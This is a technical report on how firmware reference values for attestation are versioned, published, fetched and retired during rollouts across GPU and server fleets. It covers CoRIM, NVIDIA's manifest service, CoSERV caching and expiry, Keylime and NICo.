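1. It writes a new CoMID with its own identifier, for example "15b3102115b3003300-28.39.9000", and a reference-value triple with the new digests.
2. It puts the CoMID in a new manifest and signs it.
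3. The Verifier stores the new manifest next to the old one.

Cards on the old release still match the old triple, and updated cards match the new one. The old file's signature remains valid because the file is unchanged.

The draft has two version numbers that are easy to confuse when making corrections. The version inside a measurement is the firmware's version, while the tag version is that of the CoMID document itself. The tag version typically starts at 0 and goes up when the author revises the description of the same firmware release, for example to add a missing reference value. A CoMID can also link to another CoMID that it "supplements" or "replaces".

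| What happened | What the provider publishes | What becomes of the old values |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware release | A CoMID with a new identifier and no link | They stay in use |
| The old CoMID lacked a value | The same identifier with a higher tag version, or a new CoMID that "supplements" it | They stay in use |
| The old CoMID contained an error | A new CoMID that "replaces" it | The Verifier must disregard them |

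A "replaces" link means that the earlier description was mistaken, so despite its name, it is the wrong way to link new firmware to old. If NVIDIA marked the description of 28.39.9000 as replacing that of 28.39.4082, Verifiers would have to drop the old digests immediately, and every card that had not yet updated would lose its match.

The draft provides validity periods and tag lists for retiring a release that was described correctly. A manifest can have an end date, and the Verifier discards outdated inputs in its first phase. The draft defines the validity period as the time during which the signer promises to maintain information about the file's status. The signer does not promise that the firmware will remain safe until the end date. A vendor that sets a short period to force updates has to keep reissuing the manifest for as long as it wants to support customers who are slow to update.

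NVIDIA's file has no end date in either the manifest or the header. Only the signing certificate expires, at the end of 2039. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate earlier, but that would affect every ConnectX-7 manifest signed with that key, not just the one for an unwanted release.

A tag list, or CoTL, gives finer control over which CoMIDs are active. If the Verifier's owner requires tag lists, a CoMID is inactive until a list activates it. Otherwise, it is active on arrival. The issuer could first list the old and new CoMIDs together, and later issue a list with only the new one. A list activates either all of its CoMIDs or none, so one list could bring in all eleven new descriptions for the DGX update together, and the Verifier would never work with only some of them.

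The Verifier rejects the entire list if any listed CoMID has not reached it, so a late file for one minor part could delay the values for ten others. Birkholz and colleagues leave the rules for combining several lists to the Verifier's policy, so omitting an old CoMID from the latest list retires it only if the policy lets the latest list override earlier ones.

### The Trusted Computing Group's format

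The Trusted Computing Group's earlier RIM model, an alternative to CoRIM, divides reference data into a signed "base" manifest, which identifies the product and its maker, and "support" files, which hold the expected values. For PCs, a support file can be a sample event log from a machine in a known-good state, and a Verifier can calculate the expected PCRs from that log. The base manifest contains the hashes of the support files, so its signature protects them too.

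The base manifest is typically a SWID tag, an XML format that an ISO/IEC standard originally defined for inventories of installed software. A SWID tag describes a software package and its files. That works well for a driver package, but SWID has no direct counterpart to CoRIM's environment, so the author has to fit "measurement 2 of this network card" into a structure meant for files. CoMID is organized around the hardware and its measured elements. CoRIM also has its own rules for conditions and minimum values, whereas SWID users have to take such rules from another document or from the Verifier's software.

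A CoRIM manifest can contain CoSWID tags, which are SWID tags in CBOR, and a dedicated triple links a CoSWID's measurements to an environment. An XML SWID tag must be converted to CBOR first, which invalidates its original signature.

According to the IETF wiki page, NVIDIA's public manifest service in April 2025 had CoRIM files only for the ConnectX-7 and SWID files for all other products, including GPU firmware and drivers. A Verifier that checked both the GPUs and the ConnectX-7 network cards in one server therefore needed two parsers and two ways of checking signatures.

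### The draft's standing, and files in an older encoding

CoRIM is still a draft. The history page for the IETF's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (2026) begins with revision 00 in September 2022. In October 2025 the working group began its last call, the round for final objections before a document moves on, and revision 12 was still in last call more than a year later. The draft is intended to become a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track.

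Outside reviewers have been positive overall but have asked for changes. In December 2025, one early reviewer considered revision 09 ready apart from small points. Giuseppe Fioccola, who reviewed the same revision for network operations (Fioccola, in *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*), marked it "Has Issues". Michael Richardson, who guides the document through the process as its "shepherd", considered it needed and well designed in August 2025, but also complex and tedious. He noted that nearly all its implementers were also its authors, and thought another implementation would help. Independent programmers are the most likely to notice ambiguities in a specification, but they have a lot to read. Revision 11 by Birkholz and colleagues, from July 2026, has 147 pages, and revision 12 is longer.

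The format has also changed since vendors began publishing files in it. Revision 07, released on 3 March 2025, removed two outer wrappers. The ConnectX-7 file still uses the earlier encoding, with both wrappers, although NVIDIA's service lists its last update as 14 March 2025.

The table compares the file's bytes with revision 12. CBOR can put a number in front of an item to mark its type, and all the differences involve these numbers.

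| Part of the file | ConnectX-7 file | Revision 12 | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the file | Type numbers 500 and 502 before the envelope | Neither number | No |
| Manifest | No type number | Type number 501 in front | Yes |
| CoMID | A byte string with type number 506 inside it | Type number 506 with a byte string inside it | Yes |

These differences do not affect the five measurements, but software that strictly follows the current draft cannot read the file. Before cocli, a command-line tool for CoRIM files, could display it for the IETF wiki page, someone had to convert the file to text, delete the two outer numbers and convert it back to CBOR. Deleting those numbers does not invalidate the signature, because a COSE signature does not cover anything outside the envelope. The other two differences are inside the signed payload, so correcting them would break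 NVIDIA's signature. Either NVIDIA has to re-sign its old manifests or each Verifier has to keep code for the old layout.

If neither is done and a Verifier's updated CoRIM software rejects the old layout, the Verifier loses its reference values for firmware 28.39.4082. Every card on that release then stops matching, even though its firmware hasn't changed.

Other parts of the format have changed too. The tag list was called CoBOM in a January 2025 editors' copy by Birkholz and colleagues. Revision 12 deprecates the original way of writing a mask for raw values, which a later revision may remove. NVIDIA now has a direct link to the draft. Revision 12 lists it as the employer of one author, Thomas Fossati, who was at Linaro when revision 11 came out.

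## How do new reference values reach a verifier?

NVIDIA generates the manifest for its GPUs when it builds the firmware, then puts the manifest on a download service. Each Verifier has to fetch a copy before using it. Any of these steps can add delay, and the Verifier controls only the fetch.

### NVIDIA's RIM service

NVIDIA generates its GPU manifests as part of the driver and VBIOS builds, signs them, and stores them in a central repository, the RIM Service, which Verifiers reach over the internet. The repository is outside the customers' systems, so an intruder who has taken over a customer's machines cannot alter the stored manifests. The manifests contain reference values for the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware, its state during start-up and operation, and the microcode that the driver loads onto it.

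The build produces the reference values, so NVIDIA has them before any customer can install the release. In principle, it could publish every manifest before the firmware.

The IETF wiki page that decoded the ConnectX-7 file also describes how the service worked in April 2025. It accepted two kinds of request:

- A request for the list returned every identifier, each standing for one product and release. NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, for example, is driver 535.104.05 for the chip in the H100.
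- A request with one identifier returned the manifest for that release.

Both responses had a "last_updated" field, which was 8 April 2025 for the list and 14 March 2025 for the ConnectX-7 manifest. The ConnectX-7 identifier included both the card's part number and the firmware version, so the same firmware on a card with a different part number presumably has its own entry.

A GPU check needs two manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes requesting them separately with an API key from a developer account. The requests shown on the wiki page worked without a key in April 2025.

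### Noticing a new release

Neither kind of request lets a Verifier sign up for alerts, so it has to ask. It can do so in two ways.

A Verifier can fetch reference values on demand. It gets the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU, builds the identifiers and requests the matching manifests. NVIDIA's software development kit does this automatically during attestation. The Verifier doesn't need to track new releases, but the manifest service must be available when it checks a GPU. Because the Verifier fetches manifests for whichever versions the GPU reports, a genuine but outdated release passes unless the Verifier's policy sets a minimum version.

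The other is to poll, which takes several steps:

1. The Verifier requests the list and compares its "last_updated" value with the one from the previous poll. If they are the same, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it compares the identifiers with those it already has.
3. It requests the manifest for each new identifier, one at a time.
4. It checks each signature and stores the values.

It is unclear whether the list's date also changes when NVIDIA corrects an existing manifest. A cautious Verifier would therefore occasionally request its old manifests again and compare the SHA-256 hash that comes with each.

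A hypothetical timetable shows how polling adds to the reference-value lag, the time between the first device running a new release and the Verifier accepting that release.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The vendor releases the firmware |
| Monday 15:00 | The first machine starts running it |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The vendor publishes the manifest |
| Wednesday 08:00 | The Verifier's daily poll finds the manifest |

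New reference values take 41 hours to reach the Verifier. It waits 18 hours for the vendor and 23 hours for its next poll. Fetching on demand would remove only the wait for the poll.

Polling can also return old data, because web responses often pass through caches, which keep a copy and answer later requests from it. A server normally sends headers that tell caches how long a copy stays fresh. According to the IETF wiki page, NVIDIA's service sent none in April 2025, so each client had to guess. The "last_updated" date could have helped, but it was in the response body, not in the header that caches check. To get the current list, a poller should ask to bypass caches.

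### Verifiers that depend on NVIDIA's service

Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, checks Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together. It checks the processor's Evidence itself and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (Intel, 2026). If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel returns an error and no result for either the processor or the GPU. If a long delay outlasts the nonce, the client has to start again. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability for requests made without an API key and may limit their number.

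Trust Authority can instead use a local verifier, which does the comparison without calling NVIDIA's attestation service. It still gets the manifests from NVIDIA, along with confirmation that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates involved.

Storing copies of the manifests reduces this dependence. A fleet of 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each has 80,000 GPUs. If they all run the same driver and VBIOS, checking each GPU once takes 160,000 downloads when the Verifier fetches both manifests every time, but only two when it keeps copies.

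The certificates behind those copies expire. In Intel's sample result, the VBIOS manifest's certificate expires in October 2027 and the driver manifest's in December 2027. If a Verifier requires unexpired certificates, NVIDIA will have to re-sign the GPU manifests before those dates to keep old releases passing.

### CoSERV, a common way to ask

NVIDIA's interface works only for NVIDIA's products. CoSERV, the IETF draft by Howard and colleagues, defines one query and response format that any provider could use. Its newest version, revision 07 of July 2026, lets a Verifier query by describing the device or by naming the manifests it wants.

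A query that describes the device has four fields:

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Names the conventions for this type of device | A profile for one vendor's network cards |
| Artifact type | Selects reference values, endorsed values or trust anchors | Reference values |
| Environment selector | Identifies a class, an instance or a group | Vendor "NVIDIA", model "ConnectX-7" |
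| Result type | Selects processed values, the original files or both | Both |

The example is hypothetical, since NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 manifest has a vendor field but no model field. One query can list several classes, and a blank field within a class matches anything. Each query can request only one artifact type, so a Verifier that needs reference values, endorsements and device keys has to send three queries.

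This style suits a fleet whose firmware keeps changing. The Verifier sends the same query every time, and when a vendor adds a release, the response contains another entry. The Verifier needs no prior record of the release or of how the vendor numbers it.

A Verifier that queries by manifest identifier receives whole files with their original signatures. It cannot discover new releases this way, because it must already know the identifier, but it can fetch corrections. If a provider holds several revisions of one CoMID, it must send the newest. A provider that cannot supply every requested file may return only some of them, or none.

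For a query that describes a device, each entry in the result set pairs a CoMID triple with the public keys, or key identifiers, of the authorities behind it. The Verifier can check these keys or identifiers against its own list of trusted authorities. The response also includes the original files if requested. Every result set has an expiry time, after which the Verifier must not treat any part of it as valid.

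### Why the query comes back with the result

The provider returns the Verifier's query along with the answer, which protects against caches and other intermediaries. If a Verifier asks for the ConnectX-7's values and a faulty cache returns a genuine response for the ConnectX-8, the Verifier rejects the response because the enclosed query does not match the one it sent.

A dishonest intermediary could edit the enclosed query to match. Howard and colleagues therefore require the provider to sign the query and result together unless both travel over a secure channel with no untrusted intermediaries.

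The signature does not show that the response is current. A cache can replay an old response to the same query, and both the signature and the enclosed query will still be correct. In an October 2025 draft by Howard and colleagues, each query contained the time the Verifier sent it, so a replayed answer would have shown the wrong time. Revision 07 has no such field, so identical questions always produce identical bytes, which a cache can use to find a stored answer. The Verifier can no longer check freshness immediately and relies on the expiry time to limit how long a replay can work.

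### Choosing an expiry time

In an example from Howard and colleagues, the result set expires after one hour. A shared cache may keep the response for the full hour, but a Verifier may reuse its own copy for only ten minutes.

Suppose a vendor publishes a new value one minute after the provider computed the response. If a Verifier checks again at minute 11, the shared cache confirms that the Verifier's old copy is still good, so the Verifier may not see the new value until minute 60. The Verifier can avoid this by sending a "no-cache" request, which bypasses the stored copy and goes to the provider. The provider can also tell the cache's operator to delete the old entry. The draft suggests deletion for unexpected revocations, but it would work equally well for a new firmware release.

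A longer expiry lengthens the possible wait, while a shorter one increases traffic and makes the Verifier more vulnerable to provider outages. The table assumes that a Verifier fetches a result only when the previous one expires, and that the provider has a six-hour outage at a random time.

| Expiry | Requests per year, per query | Longest wait for a new value | Chance that the outage leaves the Verifier without valid values |
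|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 1 hour | 100% |
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 25% |
| 1 week | 52 | 1 week | 4% |

With a one-day expiry, the outage matters only if the result expires during those six hours, which happens in 6 out of 24 cases.

When a Verifier misses a new value, only the machines that have updated fail, but if its result set expires and it can't get another, every machine covered by that query fails, including those whose firmware has not changed in years.

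A Verifier can reduce both problems by fetching well before the expiry time. If results are valid for a day and the Verifier requests a fresh one every hour, bypassing caches, it waits at most an hour for a new value and can keep working through a 23-hour outage. It sends 8,760 requests a year instead of 365, which is still a small load for one query.

The remaining drawback of a long expiry is that a Verifier that has lost contact can keep accepting a flawed release until its copy of the reference value expires, even if the provider has withdrawn that value. An attacker could exploit this by blocking the connection. Providers therefore need an expiry short enough for withdrawals to take effect, and Verifiers need to refresh more often than the expiry requires.

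Howard and colleagues' rules limit how far a provider can extend the expiry. A result must not remain valid beyond the validity period of the manifests it is based on, and the provider must leave out any manifest outside its validity period.

### Is CoSERV ready for use?

Howard and colleagues published eight revisions of the draft, 00 to 07, between September 2025 and July 2026. The draft lists one implementation, a proof of concept in Veraison, an open-source project for building Verifiers. According to the draft, the proof of concept covers the whole query language. However, according to slides from an IETF (2026) hackathon later in July, the team had a working end-to-end demonstration, but its code for queries by manifest identifier was still experimental.

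Lucas Pardue reviewed revision 07 for the IETF's web-protocol specialists in August. In Pardue (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-coserv-07*, he rated it "Not ready", mainly because of how it uses caching. He did not think the problems were especially complicated. Three of them bear on keeping values current:

- A provider might send no caching headers at all, in which case caches guess how long a response stays fresh. NVIDIA's service had the same gap in April 2025.
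- Web clients can ask whether a response has changed by sending back a tag that the server attached to it. If the server computes that tag from the response's bytes, a new expiry time or signature could change the tag even when the reference values are the same. Every such question would then lead to a full download.
- An outsider can time a shared cache's answers. A fast answer suggests that someone has already asked about that device, which matters most for queries about a single machine.

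Pardue suggests marking narrow queries as private so that shared caches do not store them, while broader queries can still be cached. Reference values for a firmware release usually apply to a whole class of devices, so most queries for them will probably be broad.

### Aggregators

An aggregator gives the Verifier one combined answer for parts from several makers. It may query those makers through CoSERV or through their own interfaces. For example, it could put a CoSERV front end on NVIDIA's service.

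Howard and colleagues distinguish two ways of trusting an aggregator. Under shallow trust, the Verifier accepts the aggregator's combined values without auditing them. Under deep trust, it also requests the suppliers' original signed files and audits the combined values against them. For a server with eleven separately signed manifests, the Verifier checks one signature under shallow trust and twelve under deep trust.

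Deep trust lets a Verifier detect values that an aggregator has altered or invented, but it does not reliably reveal that a new release has been left out, because the aggregator also chooses which original files to send. An omission, whether deliberate or caused by a broken connection to a supplier, looks the same as a vendor that has not published yet. To tell the difference, a Verifier has to query the vendor directly from time to time.

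Aggregators also add delay. If the aggregator polls a vendor every six hours and the Verifier polls the aggregator as often, a new value can take almost twelve hours to arrive. Howard and colleagues warn that an aggregator can become a single point of failure and can infer from queries over time what hardware and firmware someone is running. NVIDIA is in a similar position with its own customers. Its privacy notice for GPU attestation lets it collect IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs, though NVIDIA states that it deletes the data when it no longer needs them.

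### Who publishes reference values, and who does not

A query format helps only if vendors provide reference values to return. NVIDIA's service covers GPU drivers, VBIOS releases, the ConnectX-7 and switch firmware. But most manufacturers do not publish expected measurements for the servers' own firmware, according to Ryan Hurst's April 2026 post on Unmitigated Risk.

Hurst argues that the most useful single change would be for Dell, HP, Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel to release signed CoRIM files with their firmware updates. He wants Red Hat, Canonical and SUSE to do the same for kernels, bootloaders and initrd images. As of April 2026, he knew of neither group doing this at scale. It is unclear whether any of these companies has committed to it since.

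Organisations that check server firmware make their own reference values. They install a release on a machine they believe is clean, record its measurements and use them as the reference for the rest of the fleet. Each organisation repeats the same work, and anything wrong with the sample machine carries over into its reference values. This is harder for an outside verifier than for the operator, because the verifier would need matching hardware or have to rely on the operator's recordings.

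Hurst cites one IETF standard, RFC 9683, that requires software suppliers to publish reference values as signed tags. It binds only the companies that choose to follow it, and Hurst reports that most manufacturers do not publish reference values. RFC 9683 covers checks on network devices that contain TPMs, so it would apply to the switches in an AI data centre but not to its GPU servers.

The publication gap is therefore widest for the host firmware and operating system. An outside verifier that mainly checks GPUs can already get much of what it needs from NVIDIA's manifests, as long as they arrive in time.

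### How long does publication take?

Public sources seldom give a firmware's release date and its manifest's date together, so the delay between them is hard to calculate. The closest example is the manifest for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082. NVIDIA's service lists its last update as 14 March 2025, but the IETF wiki page does not give the firmware's release date, so the delay is unknown.

Even with a release date, "last_updated" would give only an upper limit, because NVIDIA may have published the manifest earlier and revised it in March. The signing certificate became valid on 1 January 2025, so the current signature was probably made between then and 14 March.

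Anyone with access to the service could measure the delay by requesting the list every hour, recording when each new identifier first appears, and comparing that time with the date in NVIDIA's release notes. A few months of records would show whether manifests usually appear before the firmware, on the same day or later. They would also show the longest delays, which matter more to a Verifier than the average because every machine that installs a release before its manifest appears fails verification until it does.

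## How do fleet operators update reference values during a rollout?

An operator that does not want to wait for a vendor's manifest can compute reference values from the software it is about to install, or record them from a machine it trusts. Wherever the values come from, the operator has to add them before it starts updating production machines and remove the old ones after it has updated the last machine.

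### Where the new values come from

| Source | How the operator gets the values | What it has to assume | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor manifest | Downloads the vendor's signed file | The vendor measured the right build and protects its signing key | GPUs, NVIDIA switches, some network cards |
| Computation | Hashes the files in a build or package repository | Machines will install exactly those files | Operating-system files |
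| Capture | Records the measurements of a running machine | That machine was clean at the time | Server BIOS and anything else without a published value |

Using a vendor's manifest saves the most work, but the operator then has to update firmware in the groups the vendor packages together. NVIDIA ships the firmware for its NVLink switch trays in three packages, each with a CoRIM file of reference measurements. The package for the BMC, the tray's management controller, always includes firmware for a programmable logic chip (FPGA), and its file covers both. According to NVIDIA, the operator has to update the two together to have a valid reference. If the operator updates only the BMC, neither the old file nor the new one matches the firmware on both chips, unless the old and new packages contain the same FPGA firmware.

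Computation works well for Linux. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, includes a tool called keylime-policy that writes a "runtime policy", a list of expected hashes for the files a machine uses after it has booted. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes those files as the machine opens or runs them. For an update, the operator could proceed as follows:

1. It points the tool at a repository that holds the new packages, in the RPM format that Red Hat and related distributions use. The repository can be a local directory or a remote address.
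2. The tool writes a policy with the hashes of the files in those packages.
3. The operator signs the policy with a private key.
4. It gives the policy to the Verifier and only then installs the packages.

No machine has to run the new software first, so the values can be ready before the rollout begins. But the operator has to trust the repository. If an intruder has put a tampered package in it, the tool lists the tampered files as good. The repository also has to stay the same until the machines have installed from it. Keylime's example reads the "latest" build of CentOS Stream 10, and the contents of that address presumably change with every build, so machines that install a day later could receive newer files than the policy covers. A frozen local copy avoids this and can save time, since the tool can be slow to read a remote repository.

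Two of the tool's options affect how much the policy proves. By default, the tool also tries to read IMA's list of files already measured on the computer running the tool, so hashes from that computer can end up in the policy. An operator that wants only the repository's hashes has to give the tool an empty list. The operator can also list files and directories to exclude, and Keylime then does not fail a machine when those files change.

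Some files, such as the initrd that many distributions build on the machine during installation, are not in any package, so keylime-policy has a separate option that reads initrds from a directory. For the boot process itself, the tool reads the event log of a machine that has already booted and turns it into a draft policy, which the operator can edit to make it more general. Keylime therefore computes reference values for operating-system files, but it does not compute them from firmware images, whose measurements vendors rarely document.

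### How NVIDIA's Infra Controller captures values

NICo (NVIDIA Infra Controller), the provisioning software behind the Dell boot log, is open source. The front page of its documentation, NVIDIA's *NICo*, lists NVIDIA's cloud partners among the intended users. NICo uses capture, on the principle of "trust on first use". The operator assumes that nobody has tampered with a machine when it first arrives, and NICo turns that machine's first measurements into golden values for later checks.

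NICo keeps four kinds of record:

- A **report** contains the PCR values that one machine sent, along with its other attestation data.
- A **profile** stands for one combination of vendor, product name and BIOS version, such as a Lenovo ThinkSystem SR670 V2 with BIOS U8E122J-1.51.
- A **bundle** is a set of golden PCR values for one profile. A profile can have several bundles.
- A **journal** entry links a report to its profile and to the matching bundle, if there is one. It also holds the machine's attestation status.

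A check begins when the machine boots the small scout image and contacts NICo's server. The server sends a challenge, which the machine can answer only with its TPM. It also checks the TPM's certificate against a manufacturer's certificate that an administrator has installed by hand. After that, the server works through these steps:

1. It stores the report and finds the machine's profile, or creates one if the combination is new.
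2. It looks for a bundle that matches the report. If it finds one, it gives the machine the status "Measured" and issues the certificate that scout needs for almost all further communication.
3. If nothing matches, it checks whether the operator has marked this machine for automatic approval, and then whether the operator has marked the profile. If so, it makes a new bundle from the report.
4. Otherwise the attestation fails, and scout tries again every minute for up to ten years.

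A machine whose values match no bundle has the status "PendingBundle". NICo can show the operator the closest existing bundle, which narrows down what changed. The operator can then "promote" the report, which makes its values a new bundle. Since scout retries every minute, the machine should pass soon afterwards.

The operator can also give approval in advance:

| Approval | Applies to | Effect |
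|---|---|---|
| One-time, machine | One named machine | Its next unmatched report becomes a bundle |
| One-time, profile | One type of machine on one BIOS version | The next unmatched report from that type becomes a bundle |
| Persistent, profile | One type of machine on one BIOS version | Every unmatched report from that type becomes a bundle |
| Persistent, site | Every machine at the site | Every unmatched report becomes a bundle |

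Suppose an operator has 500 identical servers and a new BIOS for them. The update moves them into a new profile with no bundles, so without preparation all 500 would become "PendingBundle" at their next check. The operator could instead mark one idle server for one-time approval, update it and let it boot scout. NICo would create the new profile and its first bundle, and the other 499 servers would match that bundle as they updated.

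This works only if the servers report the same values. If their boot order differs, for instance, PCR 1 differs too, so the operator has to leave that register out of the bundle or approve several bundles. NVIDIA lets the operator choose the registers during approval, and also export measured-boot records from one site and import them at another. An operator with several sites could therefore approve a BIOS at one site and import the values at the others before updating the servers there.

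With each new BIOS, operators again rely on trust on first use, so a compromised sample server would supply the reference values for the other 499. Updating a few servers from different racks and comparing their reports before approving would catch tampering with a single server. It would not catch a tampered BIOS file, because every server would install the same one.

NICo checks a machine when it joins the fleet, when a tenant returns it, and when its attestation status changes while it is idle. If a tenant keeps a machine for three months, NICo may not check it during that time. An operator that updates firmware under a running tenant and sees no failures in the first week has therefore learned little about whether its reference values are right.

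### Permissive mode, and where measured boot fits

NICo's permissive mode is persistent approval for a whole site. NVIDIA describes it as "accept anything" attestation and advises using it with caution. If a server had a firmware implant, its PCR 0 value would match no existing bundle, so NICo would create a new bundle from that value and pass the server.

The operator can still confirm that the TPM is genuine and study past reports before enforcement begins. However, bundles created during permissive mode can keep matching after that mode ends, so the operator should review them before ending it.

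NVIDIA advises using measured boot mainly in stable environments, because frequent changes require frequent approvals. Operators must also approve new values whenever the scout image changes. NVIDIA also says NICo's measured boot is not suitable for monitoring firmware other than the UEFI firmware (the system BIOS), which excludes 27 of the 29 DGX B300 version changes counted earlier. BlueField data-processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, have no TPM and do not support measured boot in NICo.

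### The order of a rollout

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group for hardware-protected computing, published *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), a short pattern for updating software that has to pass attestation. Its main instruction is to add the new reference values before deployment begins and remove the old ones only after deployment succeeds. In between, the Verifier accepts both. The pattern concerns applications inside a processor's protected environment, but the same logic applies to firmware.

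The table applies that order to a made-up fleet of 10,000 servers.

| Day | Step | Servers on new firmware | Values the Verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add the new value | 0 | Old and new |
| 1 | Update a small first group | 20 | Old and new |
| 4 | Widen | 500 | Old and new |
| 8 | Widen | 5,000 | Old and new |
| 15 | Update the remaining servers | 10,000 | Old and new |
| 22 | Confirm, then retire the old value | 10,000 | New only |

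An operator that captures its reference values needs an updated machine before day 0. That machine should be a spare or a test server with no production work, because no reference value exists yet to check it against.

The first group tests the reference value as well as the firmware. If the 20 servers run properly but fail attestation, the value is wrong or incomplete, and the operator can correct it before it affects the other 9,980 servers. The group should include every hardware variant in the fleet, since one model may need several values.

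If the new firmware is faulty, the operator rolls back. Under the consortium's pattern, the operator then removes the new version from the Verifier's policy, leaving only the old one. The servers should return to the old firmware before that removal, because any still running the new release would no longer match the policy.

To confirm the rollout, the operator needs a record of the last value each server matched. Counting successful installations is not enough, because servers that are switched off or under repair do not appear in the day's results. The week between day 15 and day 22 gives those servers time to appear.

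NVIDIA recommends a similar order for running AI models in confidential containers, where a key service releases a model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, an operator that changes firmware, the host kernel or a driver has to update the reference values before the service releases production keys. For changes to the guest image, the software inside the protected virtual machine, NVIDIA tells operators to capture new measurements, approve the policy change and preserve the values needed to roll back. This is compatible with the consortium's last step because an operator can keep the old values on file without letting the Verifier accept them.

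The same guidance calls for positive and negative tests after any update to the verifier software. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists negative tests that must fail, such as a modified guest image or a GPU with its confidential mode off. An operator could add a server running the retired firmware to that list to check whether the old reference value is gone.

### While old and new are both valid

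In the hypothetical fleet, both reference values are valid for 22 days. Each server takes only minutes or hours to install the update, so most of the overlap comes from the time between the first server's update and the last.

A single machine can also contain both firmware versions. NVIDIA's switch tray has two NVSwitch chips, and NVIDIA publishes one description for both because it expects them to run the same firmware. During an update, however, one chip briefly has the new firmware while the other still has the old. If the Verifier holds both the old and new descriptions and compares each chip separately, both chips pass. If it requires one description to fit both chips, the tray fails until the second chip has updated.

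Accepting both versions does not solve every case. Each of these parts has an external root of trust (eRoT), a security chip that measures the part's firmware. The part boots from an active slot, and an inactive slot holds a second copy of the firmware. An update writes the new image to the inactive slot. After a successful restart, the slots swap roles, and a background process copies the new image into the other slot. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, this copy may take a few minutes, and the published reference values assume that both slots are identical.

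| Moment | Active slot | Inactive slot | Matching manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Old | Old | Old |
| New image written, no restart yet | Old | New | Neither |
| After the restart, copying in progress | New | Old | Neither |
| Copying finished | New | New | New |

The reference values cover both slots together, so a part with one old and one new copy matches neither manifest, even if the Verifier has both. NVIDIA describes only the mismatch during copying, which a Verifier can handle by repeating a failed check a few minutes later. A mismatch before the restart also follows from how the update works, assuming the chip reports the new image immediately, and it could last much longer. If an operator installs firmware on Monday and restarts the machine on Friday, checks could fail for four days.

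Rollouts of different components also overlap. A fleet of B300 and H100 servers has roughly 33 changes a year. If the old and new reference values were both valid for 30 days during each change, an average of 33 × 30 / 365 = 2.7 components would have two valid values at any time.

In a post on maintaining large-scale AI capacity, Meta (2024) reported that it updates more than 50 components and has many overlapping changes under way at any time. Smaller operators can often upgrade a whole cluster in one maintenance window, but Meta considers that too risky and impractical at its size. It checks that components are compatible with each other and then upgrades them in a sliding fashion, so servers in one cluster can briefly run different host software.

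During an overlap, a fleet-wide list accepts the old version even on servers that have already updated, so an intruder could reinstall the old, correctly signed firmware on one of them and still pass the check. Policies for individual machines avoid this problem. Google generates a new signed policy for a machine whenever it changes the software that the machine should run, and it revokes the old policy. That machine's old firmware is then no longer accepted, whatever the rest of the fleet is running.

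Google stores each policy on the machine it describes so that the job scheduler does not depend on a central database. Without a further safeguard, an intruder could restore an old policy along with the old firmware. To prevent this, Google gives every policy a unique revocation serial number, and each verifier keeps a local copy of the revocation list. Google distributes the list separately and can push it quickly in an emergency. Once a verifier's copy includes the old policy, the old firmware no longer passes verification. Google does not describe how it handles the time between writing a new policy and restarting the machine into the new firmware.

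### Old versions that stay accepted

Operators soon notice when they add a reference value too late, because healthy machines fail attestation. If they forget to remove an old value, every machine still passes and nothing alerts them to the mistake. When the old release has a known vulnerability, an intruder can install that release, exploit the flaw and still pass attestation.

By default in NICo, if somebody reinstalls the old BIOS on a server, the server returns to its old profile and the old bundle still matches. An administrator can change a bundle's state by hand, and retiring a BIOS presumably requires that or a similar deliberate step.

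Operators also have reason to keep old values because a spare network card may carry firmware from a year ago, when it went into storage, and a repaired server may come back with the firmware it had before the rollout. If the Verifier no longer accepts that firmware, the machine fails attestation. Updating returning machines before they are checked is safer than keeping the old values. Meta's OpsPlanner, which schedules disruptive work, can ensure that servers are upgraded before they return to production.

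Minimum version numbers limit the damage when an operator forgets to remove an old hash from its list. Suppose a vendor has shipped three releases with the following security version numbers (SVNs), and the operator has left all three hashes on the list but set the minimum SVN to 4.

| Release | SVN | Hash on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, vulnerable | 3 | Yes, by mistake | Rejected |
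| 2, fixes the vulnerability | 4 | Yes | Accepted |
| 3, adds a feature | 4 | Yes | Accepted |

Raising the minimum version retires every release below it, including any the operator has lost track of. The operator still has to wait until the last server has left release 1 before raising it, so this step belongs at the end of the rollout, along with removing the old hash.

A minimum SVN can also reject firmware that has no known flaw. If someone finds a flaw in release 3 that release 2 does not have, the vendor will ship a release 4 with SVN 5. A minimum of 5 then rejects release 2 as well as release 3. To reject only release 3, the operator has to remove its hash.

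The rule also requires the device to report its SVN. NVIDIA's eRoT chips report it, with separate measurements for the active and inactive slots. The ConnectX-7 manifest has no SVN, so a Verifier that relies on it can retire a release only by dropping that release's hashes.

The same eRoT list includes hashes of "anti-rollback fuses". These are one-way hardware settings that make a device reject firmware older than a certain point, even if the Verifier would accept it. Setting a fuse prevents the operator from returning to the old release, so it should wait until after the confirmation step. Setting it will probably also change the fuse measurement, which would then need a new reference value.

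Operators cannot always choose when to retire old reference values. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that rules may require every system to have a fix for a serious vulnerability within a set time, which is occasionally very short. Servers that miss the deadline then fail attestation by design, even though their firmware is genuine.

### What operators have published

Google, Meta and Microsoft describe staged rollouts in public documents, but none of the documents gives both the size and the duration of the stages for server firmware. Google comes closest to explaining how it ties expected measurements to a rollout.

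| Operator | Public description of stages | Public durations | Link to reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Stops a rollout when attestation failures rise | None | New policy whenever the intended software changes |
| Meta | Small groups of servers in a repeating cycle | None for firmware | Not described |
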